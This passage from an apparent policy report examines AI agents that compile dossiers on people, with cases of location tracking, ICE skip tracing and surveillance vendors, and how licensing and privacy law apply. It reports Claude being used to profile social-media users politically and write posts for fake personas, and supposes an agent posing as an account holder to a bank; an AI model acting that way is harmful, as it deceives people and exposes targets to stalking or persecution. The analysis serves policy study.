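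Errors also cluster because an early mistake about identity carries through the rest of a dossier. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) examines an agent that compiles dossiers on scholars. The agent first finds the scholar's profile pages, and if it picks the wrong profile, every publication and grant that follows is wrong too. A separate step looks for contradictions and weak sources, but such a step might well miss a consistent, well-sourced dossier about the wrong person. An error rate of 3 percent could therefore mean a few errors in most dossiers and, occasionally, a dossier that is largely about someone else with the same name.

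Human investigators and people-search sites also make mistakes, and a 3 percent error rate may be lower than theirs. But a client can ask an investigator how they know something, and one investigator's mistake usually affects one case. An agent's dossier is long, detailed and almost entirely true, which makes its false statements easier to believe. At a 3 percent error rate, a client who checks ten random statements has a 74 percent chance of finding all ten correct.

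Suppose a woman applies for a job at a company that buys such dossiers. Hers correctly lists her address, her university and her last three employers, but falsely says that she inflated a professional award. The recruiter checks the employers, finds them right and moves on to the next candidate. The volunteers could read their dossiers and object, but this woman does not know hers exists. If it came from the service in the test case, which stores nothing, the service would have no copy for her to correct.

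## What harm has been documented?

Paleka and colleagues gave the dossiers they produced to the people described in them. Outside such studies, buyers of personal data have used it to find people without their consent, and in most well-documented cases ordinary data was enough. AI clearly played a part in two recent groups of cases, which involved skip tracing for US immigration enforcement and surveillance software that contractors built for government customers. There are few public cases of a private investigator harming someone with an AI tool, which fits the evidence that investigators use AI mostly for clerical work. The chatbot Grok has given out home addresses, but not as part of a paid investigation.

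| Case | Who wanted people found | Source of the data or tool | What AI did | What happened to the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota shootings, 2025 | The man charged with them | Possibly people-search sites | Nothing reported | The sites did not have to ask for a reason |
| Phone locations, until 2019 | Bounty hunters and bail firms | Phone carriers, through resellers | Nothing reported | Consent and credentialing failed, and the fines are in dispute |
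| Journalists in advertising data | Governments, in the suspected cases | Apps and advertising auctions, through brokers | Little reported | One contractor refused a request |
| Immigration skip tracing, since 2025 | US immigration authorities | Public records and commercial databases | Helped contractors search | Contracts pay more for finding more people |
| S2T platform, 2026 | Probably customers in the Gulf | Social media posts | Sorted users by place and politics | Anthropic banned the account at the pilot stage |

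### The Minnesota shootings

Early on 14 June 2025, a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a Democratic legislator and former speaker of the Minnesota House, and her husband Mark at their home. He also shot and wounded State Senator John Hoffman and Hoffman's wife. Prosecutors charged Vance Boelter with the attacks. According to Fortune (2025), investigators say Boelter appeared to have spent months preparing. They say he watched the homes of people he meant to attack, took notes on them, and dressed as a police officer just before the shootings.

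Police found guns and several notebooks in the car he left behind. The notebooks named more than 45 state and federal officials, with Hortman's home address next to her name. One notebook listed eleven websites for looking people up, including TruthFinder, which the Federal Trade Commission had penalised two years earlier over reports for job and tenant screening.

The list is good evidence that the suspect looked for such sites, but weaker evidence that he got an address from one. The Record quotes Jeff Jockisch, a data-broker expert and managing partner of a firm that protects executives against online exposure. He calls the evidence that the suspect used data brokers "overwhelming". 404 Media notes that Hortman's address was on her campaign website, and The Minnesota Star Tribune reported that it was unclear whether the suspect had used the search sites or other sources. Search and payment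 records from the companies behind the eleven sites could settle the question.

If he did use the sites, he faced no controls. Federal law does not require people-search sites to ask why a customer wants an address, except for uses such as hiring and lending, which the credit-reporting rules cover. 404 Media contrasts this with the aftermath of the 1989 murder of the actress Rebecca Schaeffer. Her stalker had paid an investigator, who got her address from motor-vehicle records, and Congress later restricted access to those records. Congress passed no similar law for people-search sites, although in 1999 another stalker killed a woman after buying her work address from an online investigator. That killing led to the lawsuit Remsburg v. Docusearch.

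These accounts don't describe any use of AI in the attacks. An agent could have done some of the preparation, since searching for 45 people by hand is slow and an agent would do it for $720 at the $16 a person that Paleka and colleagues measured. But anyone using a commercial AI service for this would have to send it the names of dozens of politicians and ask where they live. The developer might notice that, whereas a list of websites in a notebook alerts nobody until the police find it.

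### Phone locations sold to bounty hunters

In *I Gave a Bounty Hunter $300. Then He Located Our Phone*, Cox (2019) gave a phone number to a bounty hunter, whose usual work is finding people who have skipped bail. The phone's owner had agreed to the experiment. The bounty hunter's contact sent back a map with a circle in the right part of Queens, New York, a couple of blocks from the phone. The owner received no warning on the phone.

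T-Mobile shared the phone's location with Zumigo, which buys access to carriers' location data and resells it. Zumigo supplied Microbilt, which sold phone tracking to landlords, car dealers and bail firms. A Microbilt customer ran the search, and the result reached Cox through the bounty hunter and another person in the bail business. The $300 was about sixty times Microbilt's lowest price for locating a phone, $4.95.

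Two controls, consent and credentialing, should have prevented the sale. Each company in the chain relied on the next to ask the phone's owner for permission, and nobody did. Microbilt told Cox that the request came through a licensed bail bond company that had passed its credential checks, on the pretext of verifying someone's location before a loan. The checks covered the company and its stated reason, but Microbilt had no way of knowing that the reason was false. It cut the customer off only after Cox asked about the search.

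The carriers already knew about the weakness. In 2018, news outlets reported that Securus, a company that serves prisons, offered phone tracking to police officers, who were supposed to upload a warrant or similar document. A Missouri sheriff uploaded irrelevant papers and got the locations anyway. That June, T-Mobile's chief executive promised to stop selling customers' locations to "shady middlemen", but about seven months later Cox bought the location of a T-Mobile phone. The carriers called such sales a fringe problem. According to Android Authority, Cox's publication, Motherboard, reported a month after the first article that hundreds of bounty hunters and bail firms had bought locations through another company, CerCareOne.

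The documented harm in this case is mostly exposure. A source in the bail industry told Cox that bounty hunters had used the service to track their girlfriends, but Cox could not confirm a specific instance.

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US phone companies, did not fine the four carriers until April 2024. The fines totaled nearly $200 million: more than $57 million for AT&T, almost $47 million for Verizon, more than $80 million for T-Mobile and more than $12 million for Sprint, by then part of T-Mobile (FCC, 2024). The commission found that the carriers had tried to pass their duty to obtain consent to companies further down the chain, and had kept selling access to customers' locations after learning that the safeguards didn't work.

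The carriers paid their fines and sued, arguing that the Constitution entitled them to a jury. Appeals courts disagreed with one another. The Fifth Circuit threw out AT&T's fine, the Second Circuit upheld Verizon's, and, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Judges Uphold $92 Million Fine Against T-Mobile* (2025), judges in Washington, D.C. upheld the fines on T-Mobile and Sprint.

On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the FCC by eight votes to one, but its reasoning makes the fines easier to resist. *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026) held that the FCC can order a fine without a jury because the order creates no obligation to pay. A company that ignores the order owes no interest or penalty for doing so. To collect the money, the Justice Department must sue within five years and prove the whole case to a jury, which must disregard the FCC's findings.

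Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Seeking Refund on FCC Location Data Fine* (2026) reported in August that all three remaining carriers were asking judges to refund their fines. If they succeed, the government will have until about April 2029 to bring suits over sales that the companies say they ended by 2019. T-Mobile (2026) has also asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the law protects only the location of calls, which could matter more in the long run. If the Court rules that it does, much of the data the bounty hunters bought would fall outside that law, because a phone reports its position to the network even when nobody is using it.

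### Journalists in advertising data

Phone locations come from apps and advertising auctions as well as from carriers. App developers often include ready-made code from advertising companies, and some of that code sends the phone's location to those companies. When someone opens an app or page with advertising space, an automatic auction sends a profile of the device, which may include its location, to companies that might bid. A company can keep the profile even if it doesn't win the auction.

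A data broker's profile normally has an advertising number instead of a name. *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk*, from the Committee to Protect Journalists, collects cases where that number did little to protect people's identities. Nicolas Baudoux, a reporter at the Belgian newspaper L'Echo, got a free sample from a US data broker and found a colleague's movements in it. The sample covered two weeks of 2025 and had 100 million locations from about a million devices. That is roughly 100 locations per device, and four can be enough to single out most people.

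Basma Mostafa, an Egyptian journalist, lives in exile in Berlin, where people have followed and threatened her. German media reported in April 2026 that a free sample of commercial data showed her home and other places she went. Mostafa fears that the Egyptian authorities used such data, but the sample proves only that they could have. The Egyptian embassy did not answer questions from the Committee to Protect Journalists.

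In another case, someone asked a contractor in the location-data business to track a reporter who had obtained embarrassing information about Donald Trump during his first term. The contractor refused, and confirmed this to CPJ without disclosing who had asked. Byron Tau, a journalist who had also spoken to the contractor, does not know whether the attempt to track the reporter succeeded. Such a refusal can hinder a client who depends on a contractor's skills and access, but an AI agent and a free sample of location data may let a client do the tracking without one.

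Some companies sell finished tracking tools, such as Webloc, from the Nebraska company Penlink. CPJ cites an investigation by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, which found that Webloc monitors hundreds of millions of people through data from apps and advertising, and that its customers have included Hungarian intelligence and the police in El Salvador. Penlink disputes the findings and told CPJ that its licence bars customers from abusing human rights and that it vets customers outside the United States. However, 2020 training materials for a related product listed a US journalist as a target. The materials came from Cobwebs, the company that developed Webloc and that Penlink bought in 2023.

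A buyer can also use advertising to check where a particular phone is. In a University of Washington experiment published in 2017, researchers knew a phone's advertising number and the apps its owner used. They placed an advert that would appear only on that phone and only near a chosen spot, so when it ran, they knew the phone was there. Paul Vines, one of the researchers, told CPJ in late 2025 that the advertising system still allowed this.

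Cox, who has covered the trade for years, told CPJ that purchased data sometimes "isn't that good" and needs cleaning up. Language models could reduce that work, and UN human rights experts have warned that AI intensifies this kind of surveillance, but the cases CPJ describes do not depend on AI.

Even the possibility of tracking can cause harm. Jack Poulson, a journalist who covers surveillance companies, met a source who worked for one of them. The source realised that the company's data could probably show their two phones in the same place, panicked, and stopped talking to Poulson.

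### Skip tracing for immigration arrests

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants, has become a very large customer for skip tracing. HigherGov's *DHS ICE Skip Tracing Services*, a summary of a procurement record, lists a docket of about 1.5 million cases and a $121.8 million ceiling on orders until December 2027. The record classifies the work under the government's industry code for investigation and background checks.

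The contractors vary widely. Bloomberg Government's *ICE Bounty Hunting Aided by Geo Group's Surveillance Work* (2026) reports that Geo Group, a private prison company, won a two-year, $121 million contract in December 2025 to locate suspected undocumented immigrants. ICE also pays Geo Group to detain people. Another contractor, Fraud Inc., is based in an apartment in Conroe, Texas, and could receive up to $25 million, according to The Daily Beast.

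Project Salt Box reported in August 2026 that ICE had placed $57.1 million in new orders with 14 companies, each about triple the size of the company's first order, according to a summary by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The contractors search public records, commercial databases and online sources for a person's home or workplace, then visit to check and photograph the address. They earn bonuses based on how many people they locate.

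The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE agents aren't solely on the streets* (2026) reports that a company may receive as many as 50,000 names in a month, and that contractors search databases and use AI to help. At ten minutes a name, that many would take about 50 people working full time for a month, before anyone visited an address, so some automation is almost unavoidable.

ICE has also bought AI agents directly. 404 Media's *ICE Contracts Company Making Bounty Hunter AI Agents* found that the agency had paid AI Solutions 87 hundreds of thousands of dollars for the branch that carries out arrests and removals. The company says its skip-tracing agents quickly find "persons of interest" and map their relatives and associates. That is a sales claim, and the payments are small compared with the orders for human tracers. But software searches are cheap enough that, at $16 each, $500,000 would pay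 for about 31,000.

How much this counts as harm depends partly on one's view of the arrests, since a supporter would think a correct address shows the system working. Wrong addresses are bad on any view. If 3 percent of 50,000 addresses were wrong, one company would send someone to photograph 1,500 unconnected homes in a month. The 3 percent is based on the false statements in the volunteers' dossiers, so the error rate for addresses could be quite different. The visits should catch some mistakes before an arrest, but a tracer whose bonus depends on finding people has a reason to accept a doubtful match.

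The usual controls offer little protection here. A contractor working for a law enforcement agency will normally pass credentialing. One investigator's refusal would probably change little, because ICE can give the names to another of its contractors.

### The surveillance vendor that Anthropic banned

In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was using its Claude models to build a commercial system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls the case GTG-54009 and attributes the work to the company S2T Unlocking Cyberspace or someone acting for it. Open-source research suggests that S2T is an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The system wrote its briefings in formal Arabic, in the style of government reports, so the customers were probably Arabic-speaking and in the Gulf.

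The account gave Claude about 25 posts at a time, and Claude returned each author's location, political leaning and demographic group, with a confidence rating for each finding. The system sorted people into six groups (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora and rural) and marked members of the diaspora as supporters or opponents of the government. The account also had Claude write posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for what were probably fake people. Anthropic found more than 255 invented accounts, apparently stockpiled for later use.

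An older S2T brochure helps explain the fake accounts. *When your "friends" spy on you* (Rueckert, 2023) describes the 93-page document, which the journalism network Forbidden Stories found among leaked Colombian military files. According to the brochure, an operator could pick people to investigate from a database of known activists. Fake accounts would befriend them, join their private groups, and could send links that installed software to turn on a phone's camera. In the brochure, S2T also offered to track people through advertising data. The company did not respond to Forbidden Stories' requests for comment.

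Anthropic saw work that resembled the early steps in the brochure, but found no evidence that anyone had carried out the later steps before the ban. The case therefore shows what a vendor was preparing, with no known victim. Anthropic made the attribution itself, based partly on the match between the account's work and the brochure.

Rueckert reports that Colombian military intelligence profiled dozens of journalists between 2018 and 2019 with a tool from Voyager Labs, another vendor. One reporter who covered the scandal found a picture of a coffin on their car. Some journalists at Rutas del Conflicto, a news site the military had also profiled, stopped using bylines, and some left the profession.

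In the S2T case, Claude did the sorting, and the model-level control that stopped the project was a later account ban by Anthropic's investigators. A ban affects only what the customer does with that developer's models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*) that some actors had moved to open-source models, which they can run themselves, when Anthropic's measures got in their way.

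Anthropic describes a case in Mali in which a consultant, probably in Bamako, used Claude to write the software for Lakana 360, a platform for the state intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records. The consultant had the check for a court order removed from the part of the software that writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the service runs the platform on its own computers with a different model, so the ban did not stop its use.

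For S2T's system, Claude read posts and assessed the people who wrote them. In Mali it did engineering work, and another model now writes the dossiers. An AI developer that looks only for requests to profile someone could miss engineering work like that in Mali.

### Why the reported cases undercount the harm

Much of this tracking leaves no evidence for its target to find. Jurre van Bergen, a technologist who has worked with Amnesty International, told CPJ that tracking through advertising data, unlike spyware, leaves no trace on the phone. Reading public pages about a person leaves no trace on that person's devices either. The service in the test case would not keep a copy of the dossier, so it would have none to show the police or a court.

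Even when someone is attacked, the source of the address may never become known. The Minnesota suspect left a handwritten list of people-search sites in a car. If he had used a browser instead and deleted its history, investigators might never have learned about the sites. Resale also hides the source. Microbilt said it had not known its service was being misused until Cox described the misuse, and the target of the one search Cox could document had consented.

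Most cases became public through unusual means. Cox paid for a phone search, hackers leaked the Colombian files, and Anthropic examined its own customers' accounts. Nobody can review accounts in that way when a model runs on the user's own computer. Anthropic says its report covers the most notable and novel activity it found rather than typical misuse, so the number of cases in it is a poor measure of how common such cases are.

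Most people in the published cases are legislators, journalists and activists, whose experiences make news. A woman whose former partner buys her new address is much less likely to appear in a report, and she may not know how he found her. A job applicant who loses an offer because a recruiter read something false may not know why. Clients have no reason to publicise these purchases, and a firm that sold information to the wrong person has reason to hide the sale.

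Reports can also overstate the role of AI or data brokers. Vendors exaggerate what their products do, so the claims of S2T and AI Solutions 87 are poor evidence of what either could deliver. Critics of data brokers have an interest in blaming a broker for exposing an address even when it was also on a campaign website. These errors affect how much of the known harm to blame on AI or brokers, but they do little to offset the undercount from cases that nobody discovers.

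## Does investigator licensing reach AI-assisted work?

An investigator's licence permits its holder to investigate people for pay and helps them obtain some restricted records, and the state can revoke it for misconduct. An investigator who delegates desk work to an AI agent still needs the licence and can still lose it. The harder cases involve people who no longer need an investigator because they can order a dossier online or have an AI agent write one.

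### What a licence requires

According to the text on LegalFina, a legal reference site, California's Private Investigator Act has a broad definition that covers anyone who, "for any consideration whatsoever", makes an investigation to obtain information on subjects including any person's identity, habits, whereabouts, affiliations and character. Working out who runs an anonymous account is an investigation of identity, and a dossier covers most of the other subjects.

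According to O*NET OnLine's *License*, an applicant needs 6,000 hours of paid investigative work, or about three years of full-time employment. Applicants must also pass a multiple-choice exam on the Act and undergo state and FBI fingerprint checks. Fees total $774, and an application takes about 120 days. Since July 2025, licensees have also had to put every client agreement in writing, according to *New Requirements for Private Investigators* (2025) from BSIS, the state's licensing bureau.

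According to the bureau's *Private Investigator License Factsheet*, a company can hold the licence and employ a qualified manager to run its day-to-day business. In the test case, that manager would presumably take the exam, rather than the engineer or the customer. None of these requirements depends on how many people the company investigates, so a firm of one detective and a service that writes 10,000 dossiers a month would each need one licence.

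Investigating without a licence is a misdemeanour in California, with a fine of $5,000, up to a year in jail, or both. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 7523* applies the same penalty to a customer who "knowingly engages" an unlicensed investigator. Few people who order a dossier online would know that the seller needed a licence, so this rule probably deters lawyers and insurers more than it deters a jealous former partner.

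Some states do not license private investigators. Diligentia Group's *Do Private Investigators Need to be Licensed 2020* (2013, updated May 2020) lists Alaska, Idaho, Mississippi, South Dakota and Wyoming. Colorado stopped licensing investigators in September 2020. Some cities, including Anchorage and Fairbanks, have their own rules. *Private Investigators and Security Firms*, a page from Wyoming's criminal investigation agency (DCI), advises investigators to check with each city where they work.

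### Motor-vehicle records

Congress passed the Driver's Privacy Protection Act in 1994, partly in response to Rebecca Schaeffer's murder. The Act bars state motor-vehicle departments from disclosing drivers' names, addresses and other identifying details except for fourteen listed uses, such as serving court papers or investigating an insurance claim (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Prohibition on release and use of certain personal information*, 2023).

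One of the fourteen entries covers licensed private investigative agencies, but only for purposes the list already permits, so the agency needs a client with a lawsuit, an insurance claim or another accepted reason. A licensed investigator who looks up a woman's address for her former partner without such a reason breaks the law just as an unlicensed one would.

The licence matters partly because a broker can easily check it. In *Colorado Governor Vetoes Bill to Extend Private Investigator Licensure Requirements* (Irvine, 2020), JC Ecklund, an investigator who had worked in Missouri, said that unlicensed investigators have limited access to professional databases. But a licence doesn't prove that the stated purpose is true, as the phone search sold through Microbilt showed.

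The Act protects photographs, Social Security numbers and medical information more strictly, and the entry for licensed agencies does not cover them. Without the person's consent, an investigator needs one of four narrower reasons, such as a court case or an insurance investigation. A licence alone would not let an agent obtain a driver's photograph to run through a face-search service.

Anyone who lawfully obtains motor-vehicle records and passes them on must record who received them and for what purpose, and keep that record for five years. The service in the test case stores nothing, so it could not lawfully resell these records without changing how it works. It avoids the problem by reading only public pages.

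If someone knowingly misuses a person's record, that person can sue, and the court can award at least $2,500, plus punitive damages for wilful or reckless conduct. If an agent unlawfully pulled records on 10,000 people, the operator could face claims of $25 million. Most penalties for unlicensed investigation do not increase with the number of people investigated.

The Act covers only information that comes from a motor-vehicle department. A company that photographs licence plates from the roadside collects its own data, so it can sell a car's location without using a protected record. An investigator who starts with a plate and wants the owner's name will usually need a protected record.

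### Getting records by deception

Pretexting means obtaining information by lying about who you are or why you want it. US federal law bans it for certain kinds of records. The Driver's Privacy Protection Act forbids false statements to obtain motor-vehicle records. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 forbids using false statements to get a bank customer's information, and forbids asking someone else to get it knowing that they will use false statements. It exempts state-licensed investigators when they are collecting overdue child support with a court's authorisation.

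Congress added phone records in 2006. That year it emerged that investigators working for Hewlett-Packard, the computer company, had impersonated board members and journalists to get their call records while looking for the source of a leak.

An agent that only reads public pages makes no false statements, so none of these bans applies to the test case. They would matter if the service let its agent send messages or make phone calls. Suppose a customer asks where someone banks, and the agent phones a branch and poses as the account holder. Under the bank law, the crime requires knowledge and intent. The operator could say that it never told the agent to lie, so a prosecutor would need evidence, such as earlier logs of the same behaviour, that the operator knew what the agent was doing.

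The bans also leave gaps. An agent could pose as a recruiter and ask a woman where she works without contacting a bank, phone company or motor-vehicle department. State consumer law can fill some of these gaps, as the New Hampshire case below shows.

### The test case and its variations

The company in the test case is paid to supply information about a named person's whereabouts, associations and conduct, which closely fits the California definition. It could argue that it merely supplies a tool and the customer does the investigating, but that argument is weak when the customer only types a name, which is about as much as a detective's client does, and the agent chooses the searches, decides which John Smith is the right one and writes the conclusions.

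The company's better argument is the exemption for a business engaged "solely" in getting information from public records. In California, "public records" normally means records that government bodies hold, such as court files, so a personal blog or Facebook page would not count even if anyone can read it. The service would therefore probably lose the exemption as soon as its agent read one. Its lawyers would reply that the legislature meant to exempt people who look things up in open sources, and that people now do this on the web.

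If the company limited its agent to court, property and other government records, it would have a much stronger claim to the exemption, which would let it write any number of dossiers without a licence.

Prosecutors do not seem to have treated people-search sites as unlicensed detectives, although these sites also sell a named person's whereabouts. Applying the definition to an AI service would change that practice, even if the wording allows it. Some database companies get licensed anyway, such as the background-check firms on the Nebraska Secretary of State's list of detective agencies.

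The table shows how the answer changes with who uses the agent.

| Who uses the agent | Does California require a licence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company that sells dossiers from public web pages | Probably | It investigates for pay and uses more than public records |
| A company that reads only government records | Probably not | The exemption for public records |
| A customer running software bought from a vendor | Probably not | The vendor supplies a tool, and nobody pays the customer to investigate |
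| A foreign company with customers in California | Probably, but enforcement is hard | The definition doesn't depend on where the company is |
| An employer's own staff | No | The exemption for in-house employees |
| A lawyer working on a client's case | No | The exemption for lawyers' work |
| An unpaid hobbyist | No | No payment |

Whether licensing reaches a software vendor depends on how much of the investigative work the vendor does itself. A company that sells a program for customers to run on their own computers resembles a maker of binoculars. If the company instead hosts the agent, tunes its searches and charges for each finished report, it resembles the service in the test case. Customers might notice no difference between the two arrangements except where the program runs.

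States sometimes act against investigators from elsewhere, but a foreign service would be hard to prosecute. Wolters Kluwer (2023), a company that sells compliance services, describes a case in which Texas charged a resident of Mississippi, which requires no licence, with investigating in Texas without one. The maximum penalty was a year in prison and a $4,000 fine. Texas could reach a man in another US state, but a company in a country that doesn't extradite people for unlicensed detective work faces little risk of prosecution. California's rules for visiting investigators are also written for people who travel there. A licensed investigator from another state may continue a case in California for 60 days, if the home state offers Californians the same, and must notify California on arrival.

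The in-house exemption is the largest gap. It covers an employee who works only on the employer's own affairs, carries no weapon, and does not work for a contract security company. A company's human resources department could use an AI agent to find out which employee runs an account criticising the company, and it would not need a licence. A detective hired to do the same work would need one. The exemption mattered less before AI because most companies had no one on staff who could do this work well.

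Lawyers are also exempt, but the Bar Association of San Francisco's *Attorneys serving as investigators beware* warns that a lawyer without an investigator's licence may accept work as an investigator only as part of practising law. A law firm could use an AI agent to investigate the other side's witnesses, but probably could not sell dossiers to the public.

Hobbyists fall outside the Act because nobody pays them, though "any consideration whatsoever" could include quite small rewards. Someone who unmasks anonymous accounts for an online channel with paying subscribers might be covered. A freelance journalist might also be covered, since the Act has no exemption for journalism, although prosecuting a reporter would face strong constitutional objections.

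### Whether the seller owes a duty to the person found

*Helen Remsburg, Administratrix of the Estate of Amy Lynn Boyer v. Docusearch* (2003), a New Hampshire Supreme Court decision, applies to the test case more directly than licensing does. Docusearch was a website that sold information about people, and its president, Daniel Cohn, held a private investigator's licence in Florida.

In July 1999 Liam Youens, a New Hampshire man, ordered Amy Boyer's date of birth from Docusearch for $20. He then bought her Social Security number for $45, her home address for $30 and her place of work for $109. Docusearch spoke to him briefly, if at all. It got the work address through a subcontractor, Michele Gambino, who phoned Boyer and lied about who she was and why she was calling. In October Youens, who had kept a website about stalking and killing Boyer, drove to her workplace, shot her as she left,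 and killed himself.

Boyer's mother, Helen Remsburg, sued. People normally have no duty to protect others from a stranger's crimes, but the court recognised an exception where someone's own conduct creates the opportunity for the crime. It considered stalking and identity theft foreseeable because stalkers were known to use investigators and identity thieves wanted Social Security numbers. It held that an investigator or information broker must take reasonable care before disclosing a third person's details to a client, and that this is "especially true" when the seller does not know the client or the client's purpose.

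The court also held that Boyer had no privacy claim over her work address, because members of the public could see where she worked. A Social Security number could be private, but a jury would have to decide whether obtaining it this way was offensive enough to support a claim. The court rejected a claim that Docusearch had exploited Boyer's name, because Docusearch sold facts about her and not her reputation. It held that the phone call could violate the state's consumer protection law, even though Boyer had bought nothing.

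The duty of care applies whether or not the seller holds a licence, stores data or uses restricted records, so it would cover the service in the test case. That service sells to strangers without asking why they want the information, which the court thought was the most dangerous situation. The fact that the address was public does not help the seller much, because the duty concerns what happens when a seller gives it to a particular client.

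The case binds courts only in New Hampshire, though judges elsewhere can follow it. The court answered questions of law for a federal judge, so it did not decide whether Docusearch had been careless. A seller is liable only after somebody suffers harm and can show where the information came from. Remsburg's lawyers had records of orders, card payments, emails and phone calls. A service that stored nothing might have left them with only the card payment.

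The court also did not say what reasonable care would have required. Asking customers why they want the information would expose few of those who lie. A seller could withhold home and work addresses from unverified customers, or contact the person being sought before releasing them. An automated service that did neither for thousands of customers would have difficulty claiming that it had considered the risk.

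### Britain and Singapore

The *Private Security Industry Act 2001* gave ministers the power to license private investigators. They have never used it, and anyone can still work as a private investigator in the UK without a licence.

UK ministers have come close to licensing private investigators several times. Baroness Henig told the House of Lords in 2015 that licensing had been "within weeks" in May 2010 (Parallel Parliament, *Baroness Henig*, 2015). Ministers then put off the decision until the end of the Leveson Inquiry into press conduct, according to Security Buyer. In July 2013 the Home Secretary announced a system that would have required training, an identity check and a criminal-record check. It would also have refused licences to people convicted of data-protection offences (Fieldfisher, *New system of regulation for private investigators in 2014*). By June 2014 the Home Office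 expected the rules to take effect in 2015 (Parallel Parliament, *Private Investigators*, 2014). After a 2018 review it was still considering the matter.

According to Parallel Parliament's *Security Guards*, the Home Office opened a consultation in December 2025 on security businesses and in-house security staff, following the inquiry into the Manchester Arena bombing. The consultation is not about investigators.

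Licensing might not have covered the test case anyway. The 2001 Act defines investigations as inquiries made to obtain information about a particular person, their activities or their whereabouts, which fits compiling a dossier well. But it excludes journalism and work that consists entirely of consulting registers open to the public. The service would have an argument much like the one about public records in California.

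Britain has a voluntary code instead. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, approved it in October 2024, and the ICO's *New data protection code of conduct launched for UK private investigators* (2024) describes it as the first code owned by an industry. Imossi (2024) wrote the *ABI UK GDPR Code of Conduct for Investigative & Litigation Support Services* for the Association of British Investigators, but firms outside the association can join. Firms that join must show an independent monitor that they are competent and follow data-protection law.

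The code deals with several problems that AI dossiers raise, including "invisible processing", where an investigator collects data about people from other sources without telling them. It also covers tracing. In certain cases, a member who has found someone should get that person's consent before sharing the details with the client. This makes tracing services much less useful to stalkers while keeping them useful to families looking for lost relatives.

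SSAIB, the inspection body that monitors the code, was accredited only in December 2025 and planned to take its first applications from May 2026, according to Rowe in *GDPR accreditation*. The code has therefore had little time to change behaviour. A service like the one in the test case does not have to join, but data-protection law applies whether or not it does.

Singapore, unlike Britain, requires investigators to get police approval for sensitive assignments. In November 2021 a man hired CDiC Consultants to watch a police officer involved in an investigation of the man's father. The client wanted to know whether the officer was a "good or bad policeman". Its investigators followed the officer between December and January, sometimes from seven in the morning until midnight, and photographed him topless in his home. The client paid S$25,100, according to Tan (2026), *Private investigation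 company, managing partner fined over unlawful surveillance of cop*.

In July 2026 a court fined the firm S$20,000 and its managing partner, Tan Kok Boon, S$25,000. In September it fined a former partner, Tan Hui Ting, S$24,000. AsiaOne's *$24k fine for former partner at private eye agency over surveillance* (2026) explains that the officer worked in a protected police complex and the firm had not asked the police licensing department for approval. The three fines total S$69,000, nearly three times the fee, which the firm also gave up.

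Singapore's rule depends on the target as well as the investigator, which suits AI-assisted work. A regulator could require approval for a dossier on a judge or a police officer, however the investigator compiled it. AI-assisted work would be harder to detect, though. The police learned of CDiC's work because the officer noticed people following him, and he would not have noticed an AI agent reading his relatives' social media pages.

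### What complaint figures show

Colorado adopted licensing for investigators and then dropped it. The Colorado Department of Regulatory Agencies (2006) had asked prosecutors and the Better Business Bureau about complaints against investigators and advised against regulation. The state later created a voluntary licence and made it mandatory in 2015.

In 2019 the department reviewed the results and recommended ending the scheme. It concluded that the public was "not protected from clear, understandable harm by the licensing of PIs", according to PInow's *Colorado's Private Investigators Licensure Act Revisited*. There had been 77 complaints in less than four years. The legislature voted to keep the licence until 2025, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed the bill, and licensing ended on 1 September 2020.

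An older estimate put the number of private investigators in Colorado at about 500. If that was still roughly right, the state received about four complaints a year for every 100 investigators. Robert Orozco of the state's association of investigators objected that complaints had risen every year and that the review described them only vaguely. The published figures also don't show how many complaints led to discipline, which would be a better test of the licence.

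The 77 complaints are better evidence of how investigators treated clients than of how they treated other people, because people who never learn of an investigation cannot complain about it.

Violence Free Colorado, a group that works against domestic abuse, had helped persuade the state's regulator to bar investigators from giving clients the location of protected people. Orozco told Irvine that this rule disappeared with the rest. It addressed the danger in the Boyer case more directly than an exam does.

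### The case against tighter rules

Most investigators who spoke to Irvine wanted licensing. They said it keeps out criminals, requires insurance and gives clients some assurance of competence. Licensing also limits competition, so they stand to gain from it. Colorado's investigators were more divided than the quotations suggest. According to Voice Media Group's *The Big Nix*, the association that lobbied for a licence represented only a quarter of the state's investigators, and others opposed it because they did not want the government watching them.

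Opponents of licensing argue that other laws already punish the worst conduct. An investigator who lies to a bank, stalks someone or hacks an account commits a crime with or without a licence. Colorado's regulator took this view in a report that pointed to prosecutions and lawsuits. The same report described Colorado, which did not license investigators at the time, as a haven for brokers who used pretexting to get bank and phone records, which suggests that prosecutors were not catching everyone. Licensing lets a regulator act on patterns of bad behaviour that prosecutors don't have time to pursue.

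AI strengthens a different objection, that new duties would fall on licensed investigators, whom the state can find, while anonymous websites carried on as before. A rule that made a detective spend an hour checking each client would add $125 to the bill at Hodson's rate, while the agent that Paleka and colleagues tested costs $16, so some clients would switch. A regulator could reduce this effect by applying the same duty to anyone who sells information about a named person, as the New Hampshire court did.

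Prior approval raises a more serious problem, because in Singapore the police decide whether an investigator may look into a police officer. CDiC's methods were extreme and its client may have been unreasonable, but another client might have good evidence of corruption. A rule for AI dossiers that protected officials in the same way would also protect corrupt officials, unless a court or an independent regulator decided on approval.

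The US Constitution limits how far licensing can go. In Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech and struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of data on doctors' prescriptions. In NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), it rejected a general rule that speech by professionals gets weaker protection, though states can still regulate professional conduct that involves some speech.

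Courts have disagreed about how the First Amendment applies to people who sell information without a licence. Vizaline, a Mississippi company, used software to convert written descriptions of land into lines on satellite images and sold the results to banks. The state's surveying board sued it for surveying without a licence. In 2020 the Fifth Circuit ruled that the licensing law was not exempt from First Amendment review and revived the company's claim. In 2024 the Fourth Circuit upheld a similar North Carolina rule against a drone operator who wanted to sell aerial maps with measurements, because it saw the rule mainly as regulating conduct.

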